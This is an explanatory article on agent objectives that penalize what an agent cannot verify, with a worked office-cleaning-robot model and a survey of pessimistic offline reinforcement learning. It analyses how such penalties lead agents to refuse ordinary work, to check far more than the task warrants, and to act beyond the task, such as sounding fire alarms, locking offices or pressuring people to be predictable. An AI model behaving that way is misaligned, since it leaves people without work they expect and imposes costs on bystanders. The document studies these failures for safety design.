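# Objectives that penalize what an agent cannot verify, and the inaction or excess checking they cause

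## What it means to penalize the unverifiable

An unverifiability penalty is any term or rule in an agent's objective that lowers the value of a state or action because the agent cannot verify that it is safe. For example, a robot that cleans an office building at night might earn reward for each room it cleans and lose reward for entering any room it cannot confirm is empty. The designer added the penalty to keep the robot from running into people, but the robot also loses reward for entering an empty room if it could not confirm beforehand that the room was empty.

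Many proposals for safe agents include something like a penalty for what the agent cannot verify. Examples are uncertainty penalties in machine learning, planning for the worst case, requirements that an agent prove an action safe before taking it, penalties for changing the world, and some schemes for getting an agent to shut down. No single literature covers them under one name. Researchers in robotics, learning theory and AI safety developed them for different purposes, and the support for them ranges from theorems to simulations to argument alone. All of them penalize doubt even when nothing is wrong, and an agent can avoid the penalty in ways its designer may not like. It can do nothing, check far more than the task warrants, or change its surroundings to make them easier to check.

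### States, rewards and beliefs

Most of these designs use the language of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that choose actions to collect reward over time. A *state* is a full description of the situation, including where the robot is, which rooms are dirty, and where the people are. An *action* moves the world from one state to another. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the *reward* is a number that scores each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

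That total is usually discounted, so a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Because checking takes time, each extra reading at the door makes the clean room behind it worth slightly less.

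The robot does not see the whole state, so it works from a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. It updates the belief using Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each state by the probability of the new observation in that state, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the robot starts with a 20% chance that someone is in the room, and its motion sensor detects a person 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the sensor detects nothing, the chance that someone is there falls to (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 5%. If the readings are independent, a second one that detects nothing lowers the chance to just under 1%, and a third lowers it to 0.2%.

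The probability that the room is occupied never reaches zero, so the designer has to define "confirm" as some standard short of certainty. The evidence that counts as showing safety under an objective is its *certificate*. Here that might be a belief of at least 99% that the room is empty. In other designs it is a proof, an observed reward, or the approval of a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy to whom the agent can hand a decision. A certificate based on beliefs is only as reliable as those beliefs, and Murphy notes that computing them exactly takes too much computation in general, so real agents approximate them.

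The robot's uncertainty about who is in the room is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more evidence could reduce it. Uncertainty that comes from chance, such as the outcome of a coin toss, is called *aleatoric*. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that a change of model or context can turn one kind into the other. For example, a robot with only a motion sensor has to treat an employee's arrival at nine as chance, but if it could read the staff calendar, its uncertainty would be epistemic.

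More evidence can also leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the data come from a region where outcomes are coin flips, while a hidden fact determines the outcome in another region. No amount of data from the first region gives any information about the hidden fact, but a single observation in the second reveals it. The cleaning robot faces the same problem when a colleague is asleep under a desk. A sensor in the corridor can stay silent all night for the same reason each time, whereas the readings in the sum above were informative only because they were independent. An agent penalized for its epistemic uncertainty can therefore keep collecting evidence that will never remove the penalty.

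### Three forms of the penalty

The simplest form subtracts a measure of doubt from the reward:

r*(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, u measures how unsure the agent is about that state and action, and the weight λ sets how much reward each unit of uncertainty removes. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses this formula in training language models. A second network, the reward model, scores the language model's answers, and training can drift towards answers that score well only because the reward model is inaccurate. Subtracting the reward model's uncertainty steers training back towards answers whose scores are more certain. A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty, so the cleaning robot will enter an unconfirmed room if the room is dirty enough.

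The weak point is that u is itself an estimate. It is often measured as the disagreement among several separately trained networks. Young proves that for one family of training methods this disagreement shrinks to zero while the true uncertainty remains, so an agent using it would not be penalized for uncertainty it still has.

A worst-case objective does without the exchange rate. The agent keeps a set C of possible worlds and picks the action whose lowest value anywhere in the set is highest:

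choose a to maximize the minimum, over w in C, of U(w, a)

This is a strong kind of *pessimism*, which means valuing an option by a low estimate or by its worst case. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that if the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, the chosen action delivers at least its worst-case value with at least that probability. Enlarging the set makes this guarantee hold more often but lowers the guaranteed value.

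As long as "someone is inside" stays in the set, the cleaning robot values the room as if someone were inside, whether the probability is 30% or 2%. More dirt on the carpet will make the robot clean only if cleaning would be worth it with a person there. The set can also contain theories of how the environment works. For an agent that uses such a set, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves that, with high probability, the agent has no reward to gain from causing certain kinds of event that have never happened.

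The strictest form is a hard rule that forbids unverified actions, however much reward they would bring. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) writes the rule as a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if a verifier has shown that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The agent can carry out only actions that score 1. The system can replace a rejected action with a verified one, shift it to the nearest verified one, or let the agent choose only from verified actions in the first place.

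In practice, these forms overlap. Krasowski and colleagues got better training results in simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor when they also deducted reward each time the verifier intervened. A subtracted term also behaves much like a prohibition when λ is large enough.

Penalizing what an agent cannot verify goes beyond ordinary attention to risk, because it makes the agent account for how unsure it is about its own estimates. An agent that maximizes expected reward already counts a 5% chance of hitting someone as 5% of the harm, but it ignores how unsure it is about those figures. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes this point for an agent with many candidate reward functions. If the agent plans for the expected reward, it behaves exactly as if it were certain that the average reward function was correct.

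### Why designers charge for doubt

One reason is that some errors are permanent. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent chooses between two actions it cannot tell apart beforehand. One gives a reward of 1 on every step from then on, and the other gives 0 forever. Learning algorithms with theoretical guarantees mostly work by trying everything, which is fine if the agent can recover from any mistake, but in this problem it cannot undo its first choice.

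The other reason is that nobody can write down every danger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, whose robot should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't give it a sensible value, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it. In their alternative, the robot treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wanted. Her training maps had no lava, so any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on them. The robot therefore cannot rule out that lava is terrible, and because it plans for the worst case, it drives around it. On simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot ended up in lava less often than the literal one. Both did worse when they first had to identify terrain using a classifier never trained on lava, which is closer to how a real system would be built.

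Better training can only partly solve this problem. In Plaut's example, a robot learned to make coffee on a clear counter and now finds a vase there. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Penalizing doubt is attractive because the designer doesn't have to specify in advance how the robot should treat vases.

### Unsafe, and not shown to be safe

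The drawback is that the penalty applies to treasure as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, because gold is just as unfamiliar.

Krasowski and colleagues put the distinction formally. The actions a verifier can prove safe are a subset of the actions that are safe. If the verifier's model covers everything relevant about the real system, it never passes an unsafe action, but it may well reject a safe one. For the cleaning robot there are four cases:

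| | Robot can confirm the room is empty | Robot cannot confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room is empty | No penalty | Penalty, with nobody at risk |
| Someone is inside | Cannot happen with a sound certificate | Penalty, as intended |

Most of the trouble with these designs starts with empty rooms that the robot cannot confirm are empty. The number of such rooms depends at least as much on the sensors and the verifier as on the danger. Giving the robot a better camera or removing the doors would lower its penalties, even though the same people would be in the building.

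### The default action

An agent still has to do something when none of its options is certified, so each of these designs needs a *default action* that is exempt from the penalty, usually doing nothing, stopping, or handing over to a person. Krasowski and colleagues note that "taking no action" is normally an element of the action set like any other, typically a vector of zeros sent to the motors. Their safety guarantee holds only if the system starts in a state where at least one verified action exists.

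Whether stopping is safe depends on the machine. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contrasts a robot vacuum cleaner, which can just switch off, with a moving driverless vehicle, which may need to slow gradually and signal to others. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over, and that cutting its power may release whatever it is carrying. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds the example of a robot that is supporting a person. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) illustrates the risks of stopping with an escalator's emergency button, which can injure riders if someone presses it without cause. The cleaning robot waiting in the corridor for a certificate is harmless unless it is blocking a fire exit.

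Engineers respond by designing the default behaviour with some care. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) specifies a sequence of fallbacks for when no action is admissible. The robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that its designers verified in advance for every state in its operating range. If that fails, it backs up to the last state where it had an admissible action, then searches again among more candidates, and finally calls a human operator.

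Handing a decision to a person also has a downside, which the objective has to account for. Simeone describes two ways to do this. The objective can give abstention a negative value, or the value of whatever the person then decides. Under an objective that does neither, abstention appears to have no downside. Abstaining can also keep the agent from learning. In one of Plaut's models, an agent that declines to act earns zero and never finds out what acting would have earned, so an agent that always declines learns nothing.

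A designer can choose a default by accident, because worst-case planning depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if one of two actions scores zero under every candidate reward function, the agent will take it unless the other scores above zero under all of them. If the starting position is the zero point, the agent tends to stay there whenever its reward estimates vary widely. In their tests, the agent did better when zero was set at the average of what it would have encountered in training, though they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

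### Paralysis, overinvestment and legibility

*Paralysis* is choosing the default action when acting would be better by the designer's own standard. The robot spends the night in the corridor, outside offices that its designer would have told it to clean given the same sensor readings.

*Overinvestment in verification* means putting more resources into checking than the improved decision is worth to the designer. For example, the robot takes forty readings at every door and so has cleaned only two rooms by morning.

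A *legibility incentive* is a reason, created by the objective, to make the world easier to observe, predict or certify. The robot might switch on the lights, which nobody would mind. It might also lock each office after checking it, or set off the fire alarm at ten every evening so that everyone leaves. All of these actions reduce the penalty, and the penalty itself gives the robot no reason to prefer switching on the lights.

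Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, describes an agent that runs a car factory and loses reward if its forecast of production is too uncertain. Holtman argues from the form of the objective, without an experiment, that this penalty gives the agent a reason to gather information and avoid reckless investments, both of which a designer might welcome. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to press the people around it to become more predictable. Road engineers routinely do this to drivers, mostly to everyone's benefit, but Holtman sees a risk that an agent would apply pressure incompatible with human freedom or dignity.

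Making a penalty enormous is not a safe choice either. The same factory agent loses reward whenever anything comes within five metres of its computer. Holtman argues that if that loss were arbitrarily large, a capable agent would stop making cars and use all its resources to guard the computer against natural disasters and possible attackers, perhaps endangering people who never meant to attack it.

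## A worked model of acting, checking, clearing the room and doing nothing

The example below uses invented numbers to show how large a penalty has to be before the cleaning robot checks too much, gives up, or starts emptying the building. It is simple enough to work out by hand.

The robot stands outside one office. Cleaning the office is worth V = 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. There is a 10% chance of a hidden hazard, a person inside whom the robot could injure. Each check subtracts c = 0.05 from the robot's score. A check detects a person who is there with probability d = 0.9 and never gives a false alarm. If a check finds someone, the robot stays out and gets 0. If the robot goes in, its objective subtracts w × q, where q is the probability it still assigns to someone being inside.

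Suppose the designer thinks injuring someone is as bad as losing 1,000 points. The designer could set w to 1,000, or to 1,000,000 to be safe.

### When to check again

Going in now is worth

V − wq

If the robot checks once more and goes in only if the check finds nobody, it can expect

(1 − qd)V − wq(1 − d) − c

With probability qd the check finds someone and the robot gives up the 10 points. It can now injure someone only if a person is there and the check misses them, which has probability q(1 − d). Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves qd(w − V) − c, so the robot should check again before going in only if

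q × d × (w − V) > c

The left side is the chance that the next check finds someone, multiplied by what the robot saves by staying out. Each clean check cuts q to about a tenth of what it was, so the left side shrinks just as fast:

| Clean checks so far | Remaining chance q | Gain from another check, w = 1,000 | Gain from another check, w = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 89 | 90,000 |
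| 1 | 0.011 | 9.8 | 9,900 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.99 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.00011 | 0.099 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.000011 | 0.0099 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.0000011 | 0.00099 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.00000011 | 0.000099 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.000000011 | 0.0000099 | 0.01 |

Each check lowers the robot's score by 0.05, so the robot with w = 1,000 goes in after four clean checks and the robot with w = 1,000,000 goes in after seven. Making the penalty a thousand times larger adds three checks. The number of checks is closely approximated by log₁₀(2(w − 10)), rounded up.

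In *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) gets the same logarithm from a more general model, in which a specialist system either does a task itself or passes it to someone else for a fee. To survive a loss of size L, the system must keep its rate of missing dangerous tasks to about 1/L or lower, and standard results on hypothesis testing imply that the cost of doing so grows only with log L.

Little is wasted here because the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the penalty. By the designer's own figure of 1,000 for an injury, the plan with four checks is worth 8.80 and the plan with seven is worth 8.68. The designer loses about 0.13 points by setting the penalty a thousand times too high.

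But if the sensor is poor and each check finds a person only 10% of the time, a clean check removes little doubt, and the robot needs 52 checks at w = 1,000 and 117 at w = 1,000,000. By the designer's figure, the plan with 52 checks is worth 6.20 and the plan with 117 is worth 3.68, so the oversized penalty now wastes about 40% of the value the robot could have achieved. These results assume that the robot trusts its figure for d. An agent that assumes the worst about its sensor may check less, because in the worst case a check reveals nothing.

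### Wald's sequential test

The robot is in effect running the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* for deciding between two hypotheses. After each observation, the tester calculates how much more probable the data so far are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when that ratio crosses an upper or lower boundary. A clean check is ten times as probable in an empty office as in an occupied one, so the ratio is 10 after one clean check, 100 after two and 1,000 after three. A single detection establishes that the office is occupied.

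Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low as this test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. So the robot with w = 1,000,000 uses its sensor efficiently. If seven checks are too many, it is because the robot's penalty requires too low an error rate.

In the version of the problem closest to the robot's, each sample adds to the quantity being minimized. *On optimal quantization rules for some problems in sequential decentralized detection* defines that quantity as the expected value of a weighted sum of the number of samples and the probability of a wrong decision, where the penalty w is the weight on the wrong decision.

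Proofreading has almost the same mathematics. In *Stopping rules for proofreading* (1989), each reading of a manuscript costs a fixed amount, each reading catches a remaining misprint only with some probability, and each misprint left at the end has a cost of its own. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* derives the rule for a manuscript with a Poisson-distributed number of misprints, averaging λ, and a probability p of catching each one per reading. The proofreader should stop after n readings once

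λp(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ c₁/c₂

where c₁ is the cost of a reading and c₂ the cost of a missed misprint. Here too, making the mistake ten times as costly adds a fixed number of readings. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* points out that the same problem describes when to stop testing software for bugs and release it.

The value of a check is different for the robot because it can choose to do nothing, while the proofreader eventually has to send the manuscript to the printer.

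### What a check is worth

The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects its decision to be if it can look first, before subtracting any penalty for looking. According to *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020), Howard was the first to formalize this gain mathematically. AI researchers later applied the idea to an agent's own thinking under the name *rational metareasoning*. In one test problem from *Learning to select computations* (2017), an agent must predict which of two outcomes is more likely. It scores +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and loses a fixed number of points for every round of deliberation, so it has to work out when more deliberation would lose more points than it gains.

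A perfect check would be worth exactly 9 points to the robot. Without any information, going in at w = 1,000 has an expected value of 10 − 100 = −90, so the robot would stay out and get 0. With perfect information, it would clean the office in the 90% of cases where nobody is there, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The check is still worth 9 points at w = 1,000,000, because the robot can always avoid the penalty by staying out. The robot will therefore give up at most 9 points to check, however large the penalty, but only because doing nothing is exempt from the penalty.

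At w = 1,000, a single check is worth nothing, because the robot would stay out whatever the result. Even after a clean check, the expected penalty is about 11 points, more than the 10 points for cleaning. After two clean checks, the expected penalty drops to 1.1 points and the robot would go in. Two checks together are therefore worth about 8 points, while the checks themselves deduct about 0.1.

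Economists know this pattern from a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) describes that paper as showing, in a seemingly general model, that a small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Free information never hurts, so if information is useful at all, its returns must increase over some range. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information, and that returns diminish everywhere under one natural measure.

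The robot can only make whole checks, so this problem affects it in practice. If it looked only one step ahead, it would find that a check subtracts 0.05 from its score and brings no benefit, and it would give up immediately. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* warns that a one-step rule can stop when a two-step rule would continue. The robot would look too cautious, but the cause would be short-sighted planning, and a better planner with the same objective would get the office cleaned.

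### A blind spot in the sensor

So far, more checking has always reduced the doubt. Now suppose that one hidden person in a thousand is like the colleague asleep under a desk, out of the sensor's reach however often the robot checks. The probability that someone is inside and out of sight is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and however many clean checks the robot makes, q never falls below

0.0001 / (0.9 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.00011

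or about 1 in 9,000.

The robot with w = 1,000 still makes four checks and goes in, with an expected penalty of about 0.12 points, and its plan is now worth 8.71 instead of 8.80. For the robot with w = 1,000,000, going in carries an expected penalty of at least 111 points, more than the 10 it would earn for cleaning, so it refuses every night. It also makes no checks, because no result could change its decision.

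The robot refuses to clean any office once w exceeds about 87,000. At lower values, a larger penalty occasionally makes it add a check.

Whether this is paralysis depends on how bad the designer considers an injury. If injuring someone is as bad as losing 1,000,000 points, then staying out of a room with a 1-in-9,000 chance of someone inside is correct, and the robot needs a better sensor. If the designer's true figure is 1,000 and the rest was added as a safety margin, the robot needlessly gives up 8.71 points a night.

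Qian proves a general result about blind spots like this one. If a detector cannot tell a group of safe tasks from a group of fatal ones, it must let through the same share of both. An empty office and an office with someone asleep under the desk give the robot the same run of clean checks, so any rule that sends it into the first also sends it into the second. Qian also shows that, for the least favourable mix of tasks, a system with such a detector does no better than one that always passes tasks on, once the possible loss is large enough. Knowing how common the fatal tasks are doesn't help, because the system still can't tell which ones they are.

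One of Qian's remedies is to add a detector that doesn't share the blind spot. Suppose the robot also carries a carbon dioxide meter, which catches 90% of the people the motion sensor can never see. Two clean readings from the meter would lower the minimum doubt from about 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 900,000, whereas a thousand more readings from the motion sensor would not lower it. The expected penalty at w = 1,000,000 would then be close to 1 point, and the robot would go in. Qian's other remedy is to cap the loss itself. Soft bumpers and a lower top speed would cap the robot's loss, but only if the designer reduced w to match.

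### Clearing the room

Suppose the robot can also sound an alarm that makes everyone leave. It loses 3 points for doing so, and we assume for simplicity that this removes all doubt. The robot with w = 1,000,000 and the blind spot can now earn 10 − 3 = 7 by clearing the room and then cleaning it. Its best alternative is doing nothing, which earns 0, so it sounds the alarm.

The agent clears the room without checking first, because it would do so whatever the check showed. Nine times out of ten the office is empty, and the alarm only disturbs people elsewhere in the building.

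The robot with w = 1,000, by contrast, still checks four times and goes in if it finds nobody. It sounds the alarm only after finding someone. That plan is worth 9.4 points, compared with 7 for sounding the alarm straight away.

The 3 points cover only what the robot itself uses, perhaps battery and time. Suppose the evacuation also causes the people in the building 20 points' worth of lost work and annoyance. Counting that, the robot with w = 1,000,000 has turned a job worth 10 into a loss of 13, and staying in the corridor would have been better overall. It clears the room anyway because its objective leaves out other people's losses, however large they are.

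The obvious fix is to subtract points for the disturbance. The robot would then lose 23 points by clearing the room, more than it gains from cleaning, so it would go back to refusing to clean. The fix is worth making, but it changes neither the sensor's blind spot nor the size of the existing penalty, so the office stays dirty.

This behaviour can occur without a blind spot. With the original sensor, the robot with w = 1,000,000 prefers checking to clearing the room when clearing deducts 3 points. It would sound the alarm first if disturbing people that way deducted less than about 0.37 points, roughly the deduction for seven checks.

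### A hard limit in place of a penalty

A designer who can't decide on a value for w might set a limit on q instead. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of research on how to order tests when each has a cost, describes several ways to handle tests that can be wrong. The designer can penalize wrong results, cap the probability of one, or seek the most accurate answer within a fixed testing budget.

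With the original sensor, a cap of one in a million requires six clean checks, because q is still 1.1 in a million after five. A robot with a penalty between about 50,000 and 500,000 would also make six checks, so in this example the cap has the same effect as a penalty in that range, even though the designer never wrote one down. The two approaches are also close in theory. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) describes an argument that Wald's test, the best test under fixed error limits, also minimizes a weighted sum of error probabilities and sample sizes for suitable weights.

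However, a cap does not depend on what is at stake. The robot must make six checks before entering an office, whether it could bruise someone's ankle there or kill them.

The robot can never meet a cap of zero, because q never reaches zero, so it stays out for good. Simeone describes the same limit for worst-case planning, where the objective concentrates on the worst outcomes as the tolerated risk goes to zero.

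With the blind spot, checking cannot meet any cap below about 1 in 9,000, including the cap of one in a million. The robot may then enter the office only after clearing it, and it will do so if the penalty for clearing is 3. A strict rule chosen to keep people safe therefore leads the robot to evacuate the building every night.

Limiting the number of checks can also cause inaction. Suppose the designer sees the robot with w = 1,000,000 making seven checks, thinks this excessive, and allows it only four. With the original sensor, four clean checks leave an expected penalty of 11 points, slightly more than the cleaning is worth. The robot therefore does nothing at all, though it would have gone in with a budget of five.

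### Free checks, and rewards for certainty

If checks carry no penalty, the stopping rule becomes q × d × (w − V) > 0, which holds as long as any doubt remains and w is greater than V. Another check always looks slightly better than going in, so the robot checks forever and never cleans. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls looking one step ahead the worst of all stopping rules for problems of this kind, because anyone who follows it continues forever and receives nothing. An agent that can never know its goal is complete is in a similar position.

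Discounting usually prevents this. At γ = 0.99 per step, each check postpones a reward of about 10 and so lowers the return by about 0.1 points, even if running the sensor carries no penalty. The danger is greatest when an agent's objective ignores delay or when its checks use other people's time and equipment.

Rewarding certainty for its own sake causes a different problem. In the model so far, the robot is penalized for doubt only if it goes in. Suppose instead that its objective awards 1,000 points for each unit of reduction in q(1 − q), a common measure of uncertainty that is zero when the robot is sure either way. If the office is locked and the robot has no key, it will still give up points to make four checks at the door, or seven if the reward is 1,000,000 per unit. It makes the same number of checks as before, but the value of information is now zero because no decision depends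 on the result.

If the objective penalized the robot in proportion to q itself, a robot that was going to stay outside would gain nothing by checking. The first check raises q to 1 in 9% of cases and lowers it to 0.011 in the other 91%, which averages out at 0.1, its starting value. Checking does lower the expected penalty under measures such as q(1 − q), because a confident "yes" is then just as good as a confident "no".

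*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate software through its graphical interface, adopts the principle from rational metareasoning that more computation is not an objective in itself. A reward for certainty violates that principle because it rewards checks that cannot improve any decision.

### The conditions for each failure

Let h be the harm as the designer sees it (1,000 in the example), and let q_min be the lowest doubt the robot can reach with its sensors.

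**Paralysis** occurs when w × q_min is greater than V minus the cost of checking, but h × q_min is smaller. The robot then refuses to go in, although the designer would have. With a perfectly repeatable sensor, q_min is effectively zero, and the robot would give up because of the cost of checking alone only if the penalty were a number about 200 digits long. With a blind spot of one in a thousand, a penalty of 87,000 is enough to make it give up. A hard cap on doubt causes paralysis whenever the cap is below q_min and the designer would have accepted the remaining risk.

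**Overinvestment in verification** occurs when w is enough larger than h to justify a check that h would not. The number of extra checks is roughly

log(w/h) / log(1/(1 − d))

so the waste is minor if each check is cheap and reliable. It becomes serious if the sensor is weak or each check is expensive. If checks are free and delay costs nothing, the checking never ends, and if the objective pays for certainty itself, the robot will check when it has nothing to decide.

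The robot chooses **clearing the room** when V minus the points it loses by clearing is greater than both zero and the value of its best plan for checking. Blind spots and hard caps make this more likely because they remove checking as an alternative. By the designer's standard, clearing is a bad choice when the harm to other people, added to the robot's own loss, makes it worse than another available option. In the example, clearing is worse than leaving the office dirty if the harm to others exceeds 7 points.

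## Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty when learning from fixed data

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns its policy from a fixed set of data on past behaviour, such as hospital records or hours of human driving. Unlike the robot in the worked model, which could always take another reading, it cannot collect any more while it learns. Designers choose this method where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. But the agent has to estimate the value of actions the data barely covers, without being able to try them.

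### How gaps in the record come to look like opportunities

Suppose the cleaning robot has to choose its nightly route using an older robot's log. The log contains 400 nights on the usual route, averaging 6 points, and 4 nights on a shortcut, averaging 7. If nightly scores have a standard deviation of 4, the standard error is 0.2 for the first average and 2 for the second. A robot that compares only the averages will choose the shortcut, although four slightly lucky nights could explain the difference.

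More options make this worse. If the log contained twenty shortcuts with four nights on each, all truly worth 5, the one with the best recorded results would average about 8.7. An agent that picks the highest estimate is largely picking the biggest overestimate. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use the term "spurious correlation" for cases where a course of action with little data happens to have gone well and so misleads the agent.

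The remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each route's score. If the penalty is one standard error, the usual route scores 5.8 and the single shortcut scores 5, so the robot stays on the usual route. If the penalty is half a standard error, the scores are 5.9 and 6, so the robot takes the shortcut. To reject the luckiest of twenty shortcuts, the robot would need to subtract about one and a half standard errors.

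Agents that can experiment often add a bonus for uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty. Adding one standard error would give the shortcut 9 points against 6.2, so the robot would try it, and after a few dozen nights the results would show whether the shortcut was good. Jin and colleagues point out that their offline penalty is this exploration bonus with its sign flipped.

### Three designs from 2020

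Three methods published within weeks of each other established this approach. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) first trains several neural networks on the recorded data to predict the next state and reward. The agent then practises inside this learned model, starting from recorded states, and receives the predicted reward minus λ times the model's uncertainty. This is the subtracted penalty from the first section, with u measuring how wrong the model might be about what happens next.

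Yu and colleagues prove that if the error estimate u never understates the model's error and the penalty weight λ is large enough, a policy's penalized score in the model is never higher than what it would earn in reality. The agent can therefore maximize the penalized score without overestimating its real reward. The required λ is large because one wrong prediction can affect every later reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the theory gives λ = 99.

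The program Yu and colleagues ran does not meet those conditions. It sets u to the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts, which is not guaranteed to bound the error, and they choose λ by hand. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classes this u as a measure of chance, not of missing knowledge, and notes that later researchers tried other measures based on the ensemble. The usual choice now is the disagreement between the networks, according to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

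Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cut-off instead. They train four networks and measure the distance between the two most different predictions for each state-action pair. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the pair counts as unknown, meaning that the agent cannot guarantee the model's accuracy there. Taking that action in the model sends the agent to a state called HALT, where it stays forever and loses reward on every step. Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be right about some of these pairs, which are then like the empty room that the robot cannot confirm is empty.

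Under MOPO's deduction, the agent can cross a short uncertain stretch if the reward beyond it outweighs the deduction, whereas MOReL's halt state ends the attempt at the first unknown step. Yu and colleagues tested whether MOPO could use this freedom by giving it a record of a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" learning to run, then rewarding the agent for jumping as well. MOPO scored about 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best episode in the record and 2,971 for the same kind of method without a penalty.

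A recent variant, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ends the episode at an unknown state-action pair and gives zero reward from then on, whereas MOReL would typically impose a large negative reward. Ending the episode this way deters the agent only if continuing would have earned more than zero. In a task where every step has a negative reward, an agent trained this way would have a reason to seek out unknown pairs.

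Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, does without a model of the world. It works on the *Q-function*, an estimate of the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. Ordinary Q-learning updates each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action, so an overestimate of one action spreads to all the states that lead to it. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

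α × (average Q of the actions the policy favours − average Q of the actions in the record) + ½ × (squared prediction error)

The first term lowers the estimated value of actions the agent would choose and raises that of actions in the record. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the prediction error holds the estimates for recorded actions in place, so the term mostly lowers suspiciously high values for actions outside the record. With a suitable α, this gives a low estimate of the policy's average value, though individual actions may still be overrated.

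Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with what each policy actually earned. For a simulated one-legged hopper, CQL's prediction was too low by 43 points, and a cruder version without the upward push was too low by 151. A standard safeguard, training two networks and using the lower estimate, gave a prediction that was 3.7 million too high. With twenty networks, it was still about 24,000 too high. Taking the lowest estimate from an ensemble therefore does not guarantee pessimism, because networks trained on the same record can make the same mistake.

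### What the record has to cover

Earlier theory mostly assumed that the record covered every state and action reasonably well, which real records rarely do. Jin and colleagues drop that assumption and split the agent's shortfall against the best policy into three parts: spurious correlation, the record's lack of information about the best policy, and any failure to optimize fully. A penalty that bounds the estimation error with high probability removes the first part. The second remains, and depends only on how well the record covers the states and actions the best policy would go through. If the log covers the cleaning robot's best route well, it does not need to include nights in places off that route, such as the basement.

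Jin and colleagues prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can do much better in the worst case than subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. Their guarantee assumes that the data come from the same environment the agent will face. It no longer holds if, for example, a robot learns from an older robot's log of a building whose walls have since been moved.

Kidambi and colleagues derive a similar limit in terms of time. With unlimited data and perfect planning, MOReL's shortfall is at most

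2R / (1 − γ) × E[γ^T]

where R is the largest possible reward and T is the step at which the best policy would first enter unknown territory. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, a best policy that leaves the known region after 10 steps allows a shortfall of up to 181 points, out of a possible 200. If it leaves after 500 steps, the limit is about 1.3. They also construct problems in which every offline method must lose nearly this much. Some avoidance is thus the fault of the record, and a smaller penalty would only replace it with guessing.

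Both this analysis and MOPO's assume the agent knows the reward function. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a version of MOReL that must also learn the rewards.

### Avoidance without checking

In the worked model, each clean check lowered the penalty for going in. In offline learning, the penalty depends on a fixed dataset that the agent cannot add to while learning, so a policy that takes an unfamiliar corridor in the learned model incurs the same penalty on the hundredth attempt as on the first. The agent can reduce its penalties only by staying where the data are dense. Too large a penalty therefore leads to avoidance rather than excess checking, which could come only from the people who decide how much more data to collect.

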